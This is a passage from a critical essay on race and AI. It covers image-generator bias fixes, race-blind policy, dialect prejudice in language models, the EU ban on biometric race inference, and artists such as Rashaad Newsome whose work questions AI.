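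OpenAI's repair did work in one sense. Users who asked for a picture of a lawyer after July 18 were more likely to see one who was not a white man, which matters if pictures teach people what lawyers look like. Elam's criticism applies to how OpenAI did it. Somebody drew up a list of identities, and the software added them to people as surface details, without changing what the model had learned about lawyers.

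The successor, DALL-E 3, did the same thing openly. When Offert and Phan asked it for an image of a lawyer with a blank sign, ChatGPT rewrote the request to specify a "young East Asian male lawyer" and showed them the new wording. They still consider this a quick fix, but it seems to be an improvement because it lets users see the added words and object to them.

### Race-blind design

Google made a similar adjustment and got into much more trouble. In February 2024, when users asked its Gemini chatbot for historical pictures, it produced images of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms, among other things. Google suspended the chatbot's generation of pictures of people. The company said it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to account for cases that clearly should not show a range.

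Supporters of race-blind design think the mistake was to adjust for race at all. They hold that people should get the same treatment whatever their race, and that a company that sorts people by race to help them is still sorting them by race. The US Chief Justice, John Roberts, stated the principle in the 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions: "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it." The rule is easy to understand, and nobody has to trust an engineer to decide how many lawyers should be East Asian. The proposal that nobody should choose racial categories is a better reply to Elam than it may look, because she complains that somebody always has to choose them.

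President Trump's executive order of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, draws on this view. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" a dogma that developers must not build into them. The order applies only to federal purchases, so companies can still sell other models to everyone else. It makes an exception for judgments "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". DALL-E 3's visible rewriting of prompts would probably be more likely to qualify than the hidden words DALL-E 2 added to them.

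One of the order's main examples is Gemini's pictures of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings of the wrong race or sex. A race-blind model could not have avoided this mistake, because it could not detect that the pictures were wrong. To depict history accurately, a model needs information about who was excluded from which roles. The order therefore calls for something other than race-blindness, at least about the past.

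Angelina Wang and colleagues studied this ability in 2025 under the name "difference awareness", meaning that a model treats groups differently where it should. For example, the US military draft applies only to men, so a model that gives the same answer for men and women is wrong. The researchers wrote about 16,000 questions and tested ten models on them. Some questions were about facts, such as the draft, and others were about values, such as whether the same insult does more harm to one group than to another. They found that difference awareness is distinct from what the usual fairness tests measure, and that some existing methods of reducing bias made it worse. A defender of equal treatment can accept all the researchers' answers to the factual questions and still reject their answers to the questions about values.

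The other difficulty is that a model's output can depend on race even when nobody has mentioned it. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and asked about the speaker. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial, the models convicted these speakers in 68.7% of cases, compared with 62.1% for speakers of standard American English. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases, compared with 22.8%. Yet when the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the more recent models' answers were mostly favorable. Training on human feedback had improved what the models said openly about African Americans but had not removed the prejudice about dialect.

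No court sentences people based on a tweet, and the newest model in the study was GPT-4. But the problem has persisted in later models. Törnberg's 2026 test of 19 models found similar reactions to names, again without any mention of race, so a rule against mentioning race would not have prevented the problem in either study.

Defenders of race-blindness can fairly cite these results as support, since they want to forbid treating people differently by race, and the models were doing that. But Hofmann and Törnberg found the unequal treatment by designing tests around race, so anyone who wants a race-blind product has to be willing to take race into account when testing it.

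Elam rejects color-blindness for a different reason. In 2024 Elam wrote that the theory of racial formation challenges the "myth" of color-blindness. If people still treat one another differently by race, a system that ignores race does nothing to change that. This argument is persuasive for housing or policing, where the past still has a strong effect, but less so for a chatbot that helps with tax returns, where most people of any race probably want the same answer as everyone else.

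### Safety, risk and the European ban

The remaining rivals are regulators, who prefer to talk about safety and risk, two words Elam distrusts. In 2022 she wrote that "safety" usually means only minimizing harm or death, "a low bar indeed", and that it can obscure questions of equity, justice and power. In 2024 she said much the same of "risk", which has a history in banking and insurance (Elam). Her example is the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a US agency of the 1930s that rated neighborhoods where Black people lived as risky investments. She argues that in business today, reducing risk often just means protecting a company from lawsuits and a bad reputation.

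The history is a serious point, but it leaves open whose risk a rule addresses. A bank may use "risk" to mean the danger to its loans, while a regulator may mean the danger to people who are refused loans. The EU's AI Act addresses risk to people, since it counts harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. In a footnote to her 2024 essay, Elam cites the Act as a present-day example of classifying bias as a risk. She does not mention that the Act also forbids something very close to what she objected to in 2022.

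Article 5 of the Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that sort individuals by their biometric data, such as facial images, to infer their race. The same ban covers political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation. It applies even when the inferences are accurate. Elam makes no exception for accuracy either, so European law is closer to her view on this point than most engineers are.

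An app like Ethnicity Estimate would probably fall under the ban if a company offered it in the EU today. The argument that the app estimates ethnicity or nationality, while the Act mentions only race, seems weak, though no court appears to have ruled on it. The company could also argue that the feature is a minor part of a photo app, but the exemption for minor features covers only those that another service strictly needs for technical reasons, and photo editing does not need an ethnicity estimate. The ban would not apply to users who try the app for fun, because the Act does not bind people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

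The ban is narrow in other ways. It allows the labeling of lawfully acquired datasets, so audits like *Gender Shades* remain possible, and it exempts some sorting of biometric data by police. It also doesn't cover the face generators, since the people in their pictures don't exist, or the consultant who offered to swap a white model for a Black one.

The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 draw a distinction that Elam could have used in her essay. They say that a system that claims to infer a person's race from their voice is illegal, but one that sorts people by skin color is not. This treats skin color as a neutral fact, even though a seller who wants to sort people by race could sort them by a chart of skin shades instead. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which may decide otherwise.

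None of this applies to the police searches in Britain, because Britain has left the EU. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promises new safeguards and an independent watchdog. If the watchdog had already existed, it might have learned about the threshold before newspapers reported it.

### Facts and values

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Testers can check whether a model reacts to dialect, or whether a new algorithm makes equal errors on a given set of photographs. They could also find out how many of the matches that British police lost in 2024 were real, which would tell us a lot about whether the complaints were justified.

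Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same figures. People would still disagree about how many leads police should give up to spare an innocent person from questioning, and about whether equal treatment means one rule for everybody or a rule that takes account of how people have been treated before. They would also disagree about whether anyone should be allowed to sell a machine that infers race from a face, even if it is always right. Accuracy tests can't settle that last question, which Europe has answered with a ban.

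Whether a system is "biased" is partly a question of values. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, reports research showing that no single measure of fairness can reliably assess bias in face recognition. At the higher threshold, for example, the British software treated every group alike in false matches but not in missed suspects. The National Physical Laboratory will also call a system equitable when the differences between groups are "inconsequential for the data subject". Someone has to decide which differences are inconsequential, and a police chief who needs leads may disagree with a woman whose old custody photograph keeps coming up.

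## Artists who use AI to question it

Police chiefs and engineers usually make such decisions, and Elam wants artists to have a say in them. She puts the most hope in artist-technologists (artists who build or adapt technology as part of their work), especially those of color.

### Being, a robot that may turn away

Elam discusses *Being*, by the multimedia artist Rashaad Newsome, more fully than any other work. Being is an animated figure on a screen, with a wood-paneled body and a face based on a mask of the Chokwe people of central Africa. Newsome calls it a digital griot, after the West African storytellers who keep a community's history. It recites poems, gives lectures and dances vogue, a style from the balls held by Black and Latino queer New Yorkers. Newsome recorded vogue dancers with motion capture and gave the language software African American Vernacular English and texts by writers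 such as bell hooks and Audre Lorde.

People expect a talking machine to do as they ask. If a visitor's question is boring, Being may turn its back, and Elam calls this refusal "a radical gesture". A visitor who feels snubbed has noticed that they expected obedience, an expectation Siri never challenges. Elam also calls Being "uppity", a word white Americans used for Black people who would not stay in their place, and she means it as praise. She links robots to slaves through the Czech origin of "robot", which she translates as "slave". The word comes from *robota*, forced labor, which supports her point almost as well. Newsome told Steinhauer, in *Sympathy for the Robot*, that designing assistants like Siri and Alexa amounts to "essentially making a slave".

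The first version of Being was a guide to Newsome's exhibition in San Francisco in early 2020, and both its answers and its refusals were scripted. It would announce, "Girl bye, I need to express myself", and break off to dance or read from Michel Foucault. Newsome spoke of giving it "the gift of agency", but even when it rebelled, it was following its maker's instructions. This would matter a lot if Being were meant as evidence about machines, but it matters less for the criticism, because an actor playing a rebellious servant also follows a script, and the audience can still learn what it expects of servants.

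For the second version, Newsome used an open language model called GPT-Neo and then GPT-3. Elam compares GPT-3 to Adams's dynamo and offers Newsome's artwork as an alternative to awe of technology, but she does not mention that the artwork came to run on GPT-3. Newsome defends his approach on practical grounds, saying that one small studio cannot compete with a technology giant but can use its resources. Elam also presents his work as a counter to Mark Zuckerberg's motto, "move fast and break things", without mentioning that Zuckerberg's company, Meta, was a sponsor of Newsome's 2022 New York exhibition, *Assembly*.

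Elam says that more inclusive data will not solve AI's problem with race, which raises a question about the texts Newsome added. The best answer is probably that he does not claim his collection represents everybody. He chose particular writers and says who they are, and Being tells audiences that it imitates the poet Dazié Rustin Grego-Sykes. The texts he added are therefore close to the opposite of a "view from nowhere", but nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the rest of the data in the same way.

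Steinhauer reports that Elam invited Newsome to Stanford's AI institute, where he was a visiting artist from 2020 to 2022 and began the second version of *Being*. The *Daedalus* essay praises *Being* without mentioning this connection, although a footnote in the 2024 essay cites a Stanford video whose title calls Newsome a visiting artist. Elam had backed the project she was praising, though critics often know the artists they write about, and her reading may still be right.

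### Wampum, a homemade memory and blonde braids

Amelia Winger-Bearskin, an artist of the Seneca-Cayuga Nation, criticizes the idea that AI is new. Wampum are shell beads that the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) weave into belts to record agreements. Winger-Bearskin calls wampum an "antecedent technology" of blockchain, a record copied across many computers so that no single owner can secretly alter it. She also asks people who make technology to honor their debt to the seven generations before them and to leave something of value for the seven that follow.

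Winger-Bearskin's "antecedent" has the same weakness as Elam's "antecedences". Elam writes of Indigenous practices that Europeans borrowed and adapted, but she gives no evidence that the inventors of blockchain borrowed anything from wampum. Comparing the two works better as criticism than as history. Blockchain's supporters want a record that strangers can rely on without trusting each other, whereas a wampum belt works because living people know what it means and feel bound by it. Winger-Bearskin complains that borrowers take the idea and leave those people out, which she compares to "plucking a plant out of its soil".

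Winger-Bearskin also has a practical proposal, based on software dependencies, which are other code that a program needs in order to run. She wants makers to build conditions on a program's use into its design in a similar way, and gives the example of a program for a no-kill cat shelter. Elam does not say what would stop someone from copying the program and deleting the condition. The rule of seven generations is even harder to enforce, but it sets a definite requirement for a company. Seven generations is roughly 175 years, so the company would have to consider harms that appear in the 2070s.

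Elam devotes only one sentence to M Eifler, saying that Eifler's *Prosthetic Memory* and *Masking Machine* rethink what "optimization" means. Both appeared in *Recoding CripTech*, an exhibition of work about disability and technology. Eifler keeps handmade journals and video diaries because a brain injury damaged Eifler's long-term memory. In *Prosthetic Memory*, software recognizes a journal page and plays the matching video. The work suits one person and runs at the speed of turning a page, whereas a company would probably advertise a memory aid by how much it stores or how close it brings the user to a normal memory. People who promise to optimize human beings usually have in mind an imagined standard person, whom the scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson calls the "normate".

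The Nigerian artist Minne Atairu, whom Elam does not discuss, has used the image generator Midjourney to make portraits of Black women with blonde braids. A generator learns which features tend to appear together, and in most collections of photographs blonde hair probably appears with pale skin. Atairu's request therefore tests whether the software treats hair color as a sign of race. Newsome told Steinhauer about seeing a similar combination in person, on a girl in Brooklyn, darker than he is, with blue eyes and a blonde lace-front wig, who is "playing with all the colors in the coloring box". A menu of features could reproduce her face, but it would not show that she is playing with those colors.

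### The dispute with Stark and Crawford

All of this takes some technical skill, a subject on which Elam disagrees with Luke Stark and Kate Crawford, two scholars of AI's social effects. For *The Work of Art in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), they interviewed 33 artists who work with digital data. Elam quotes their view that artists belong at the center of debates about AI ethics, but she objects to their closing claim that a lack of technical literacy hinders understanding of the ethical issues digital art raises.

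Elam replies that asking only artists and other nontechnical people to retrain is "subtle gatekeeping". It assumes that artists have the time and money for a second education, while technologists are too busy with important work for one. She adds that technical training is never neutral, because it teaches particular ways of thinking along with skills. She would welcome equivalent advice to engineers to study the arts and learn at least a little about feminist, disability and race studies.

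This is only partly fair to Stark and Crawford. In the passage Elam quotes, they suggest that weak technical knowledge may impair the judgment of "art critics", not artists. They make a milder claim about artists, that closeness to computer science "seemed to offer some artists a clearer lens" on ethics. They don't say in either remark that artists need a qualification to be heard. Their abstract even begins with Elam's own complaint, that discussions of data ethics center on computer scientists, engineers and designers and pay far less attention to artists. They add that the artists generally worked out their ethics in conversation with other practitioners and in relation to the history of art, so they hardly treat computer science as the source of the artists' insight.

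Elam's own examples also fit Stark and Crawford's account fairly well. Newsome learned a programming language at a residency in New York and used it to turn a Nintendo Wii into an instrument for conducting a choir. Winger-Bearskin chairs a university program on AI and the arts. Catie Cuan, the third artist in the 2024 essay, has a doctorate in mechanical engineering.

Still, Elam is right that engineers have something to learn from artists, and Gaskins (2022), in *Interrogating AI Bias through Digital Art*, gives a better example than any of Elam's. Software for computer-generated people often imitates how light enters skin and scatters beneath the surface, which produces a soft glow. According to the researcher Theodore Kim, this effect dulls darker faces, whose appearance depends more on light reflecting off the surface. Painters know this, and Gaskins, an artist herself, suggests that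 developers could use Kehinde Wiley's portraits as a guide, since Wiley brings out dark skin with concentrated paint and backlighting.

### Friction, duration and liveness

In 2024 Elam sets three values, friction, duration and liveness, against the industry's love of size, speed and efficiency. Friction is the opposite of the frictionlessness she had already criticized. Duration means that the time a process takes is valuable in itself, and liveness means meeting others, including robots, in person and in real time.

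Elam's example of duration is Cuan, who has danced with an industrial robot arm for as long as eight hours. Elam sees this as a way of opting out of AI's breathless pace, which leaves people feeling that they are always behind. Eight hours is also the length of a working shift, and industrial arms do work that people used to do. Elam does not mention that Cuan gets tired while the arm doesn't, but this difference seems at least as important as the slowness. Cuan herself is interested in movement. She points out that many devices restrict our bodies, as when we type on a small keyboard in an airplane seat, and that how a robot moves around people is a question for a choreographer. Engineers face the same question when they decide how fast a robot in a hospital corridor should approach a patient.

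Elam needs to defend friction more fully than she does. It doesn't help someone filling in a benefits claim, and a wheelchair user facing a staircase already has too much of it. Because Elam connects Cuan's work to disability art, she needs to explain which kinds of friction are worth having. Perhaps friction is worth having when it reveals a choice that someone else made for the user, but not when it only wears the user out.

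Being's workshop at the 2024 Sundance Film Festival shows how hard it is to keep to these values. As Steinhauer describes it, Being lectured on oppression for under nine minutes and then invited people to a microphone to describe their own. Each speaker had one minute, with an on-screen warning at 30 seconds, and Being replied with stock answers from a database. Grace Han, a doctoral student in art history at Stanford, swore at the AI from the dark. Newsome swore back over the loudspeakers and refused to come on stage until someone removed the heckler. Festival officials threw out the last person to have spoken at the microphone instead of Han.

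Han later objected to the attempt to "hyper-maximize and optimize" people's time. The objection is a good one, because a work that Elam praises for its friction had put a timer on people's accounts of oppression. The friction came from the audience, about fifteen of whom stood outside afterward and argued about what had happened. Newsome wants Being to make people think critically, and Steinhauer says that by this measure the workshop was "a paradoxical success".

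### Does the art change how anyone builds AI?

Elam says storytelling affects "everything from product design to public policy". Her evidence, given in an endnote, is that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told *The New York Times* that an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* had partly informed his plan to stop showing how many likes a post had received. In this example, fiction did reach an executive with the power to change a product, but the product was a like counter, not an AI system, and the story came from a hit series, not from an artist-technologist. In 2021, a year before Elam's essay, Instagram settled for letting users choose whether to hide the counts.

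A better case is *ImageNet Roulette*, which Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen released in 2019. It labeled people's selfies with categories from ImageNet, a huge set of photographs that researchers used to train AI. Gaskins cites reports that the labels were often racist and misogynistic. Within days of the project spreading online, ImageNet's maintainers announced that they would remove about 600,000 pictures of people. They had already been working on the problem for about a year, so the artwork probably contributed more to the publicity than to the decision. Making the artwork also required knowing what was inside a training set, which supports the case for technical literacy.

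Elam's list of artist-technologists includes Joy Buolamwini, whose *Gender Shades* audit led companies to change their products. But the audit relied on error counts, the kind of evidence Elam trusts least.

Stephanie Dinkins, who is also on the list, tries to change how AI gets made. Gaskins describes Dinkins's earlier *AI.Assembly*, which brought artists, programmers and activists together to think up prototypes. In 2025 Dinkins set up *If We Don't, Who Will?* in a shipping container in Downtown Brooklyn, where the public contributed stories that AI turned into pictures. Unlike most contributors to training sets, these people knew they were contributing and could see what became of their stories. The project will not supply enough data for a commercial model, so its influence depends on whether developers copy the procedure. Gaskins predicts that workshops, films and exhibitions like these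 will produce more human-centered AI, but she names no commercial system that they have changed.

Elam might call this the wrong test. She writes that the impact of a work like Being "extends incalculably to the imagination", and that it may appear only years later or in a person reading alone. She is arguing with philanthropists who judge a gift by its measurable results, and she cites the philosopher Peter Singer, who in her account thinks the arts do no good. Singer's actual argument, which is harder to answer, is that the money would do more good elsewhere, for example by preventing blindness.

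There can be evidence of an exhibition's effects even if they can't be totaled, though a questionnaire at the exit would miss most of what matters. Elam herself uses one such piece of evidence, Mosseri's remark. Researchers could also ask the engineers who met Newsome at Stanford whether they later did anything differently, or interview visitors a year after a show. Grego-Sykes told Steinhauer that he recognized his own style for the first time when he saw Being imitate it over and over, which is good evidence of an effect on a poet. Elam needs similar evidence from people who build AI to show an effect on AI, because a company has no reason to act on a claim that nothing could count against.

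### Artists who refuse

While reporting on Being, Steinhauer thought of Audre Lorde's warning that "the master's tools will never dismantle the master's house." The warning is an argument against Being, yet Lorde is one of the writers whose work Newsome gave the robot.

Many artists agree with Lorde. For *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States between March and May 2024. They asked for both positive and negative views of generative AI, but most of the artists who came forward disliked it, and eight never used it. The artists objected that companies had trained the models on artists' work without consent, that managers would use the results to cut jobs or shorten deadlines, and that an AI-generated picture loses its connection to a person. One artist no longer posts work online and shows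 it only "person to person".

The researchers begin with an example Elam could have used. Near the end of his life, Keith Haring left a painting incomplete to show how AIDS cuts lives short. In late 2023, someone posted a version that generative AI had "finished". The software filled in the empty part of the canvas as though it were a defect. This is a clearer case of what Elam calls algorithmic ahistoricity than her own example from Maya Angelou.

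People hunting for machine-made pictures sometimes wrongly accuse artists of using AI, so some artists now record themselves drawing to prove that they did not. Refusal also may not change much, and one participant doubted that writers' requests not to scrape their stories would stop anybody. The study is small and lists participants as white, Asian or Hispanic/Latina but none as Black, so it cannot be used to estimate how common refusal is among the artists Elam has most in mind.

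Not everyone refused completely. One science fiction writer would never let AI write her stories but used it to edit pitch letters. Several artists liked early image generators' strange pictures, in which, as one put it, "you could see a machine struggling". Caramiaux and Fdili Alaoui (2022), in *Explorers of Unknown Planets*, also found artists who deliberately use AI's unpredictability while resisting the culture of AI research. As the generators become more realistic, artists have less of this strangeness to use. Taylor and colleagues suggest a system that would make only one image a week, which is very close to Elam's idea of duration.

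Newsome reasonably replies to those who refuse to use AI that if artists stay away, people like Elon Musk will decide what it becomes. This does not answer the objection about consent. Grego-Sykes worked with Newsome and was glad to see what Being did with his poems. But OpenAI did not ask permission from the people whose web pages went into GPT-3, and Newsome could not ask them on its behalf.
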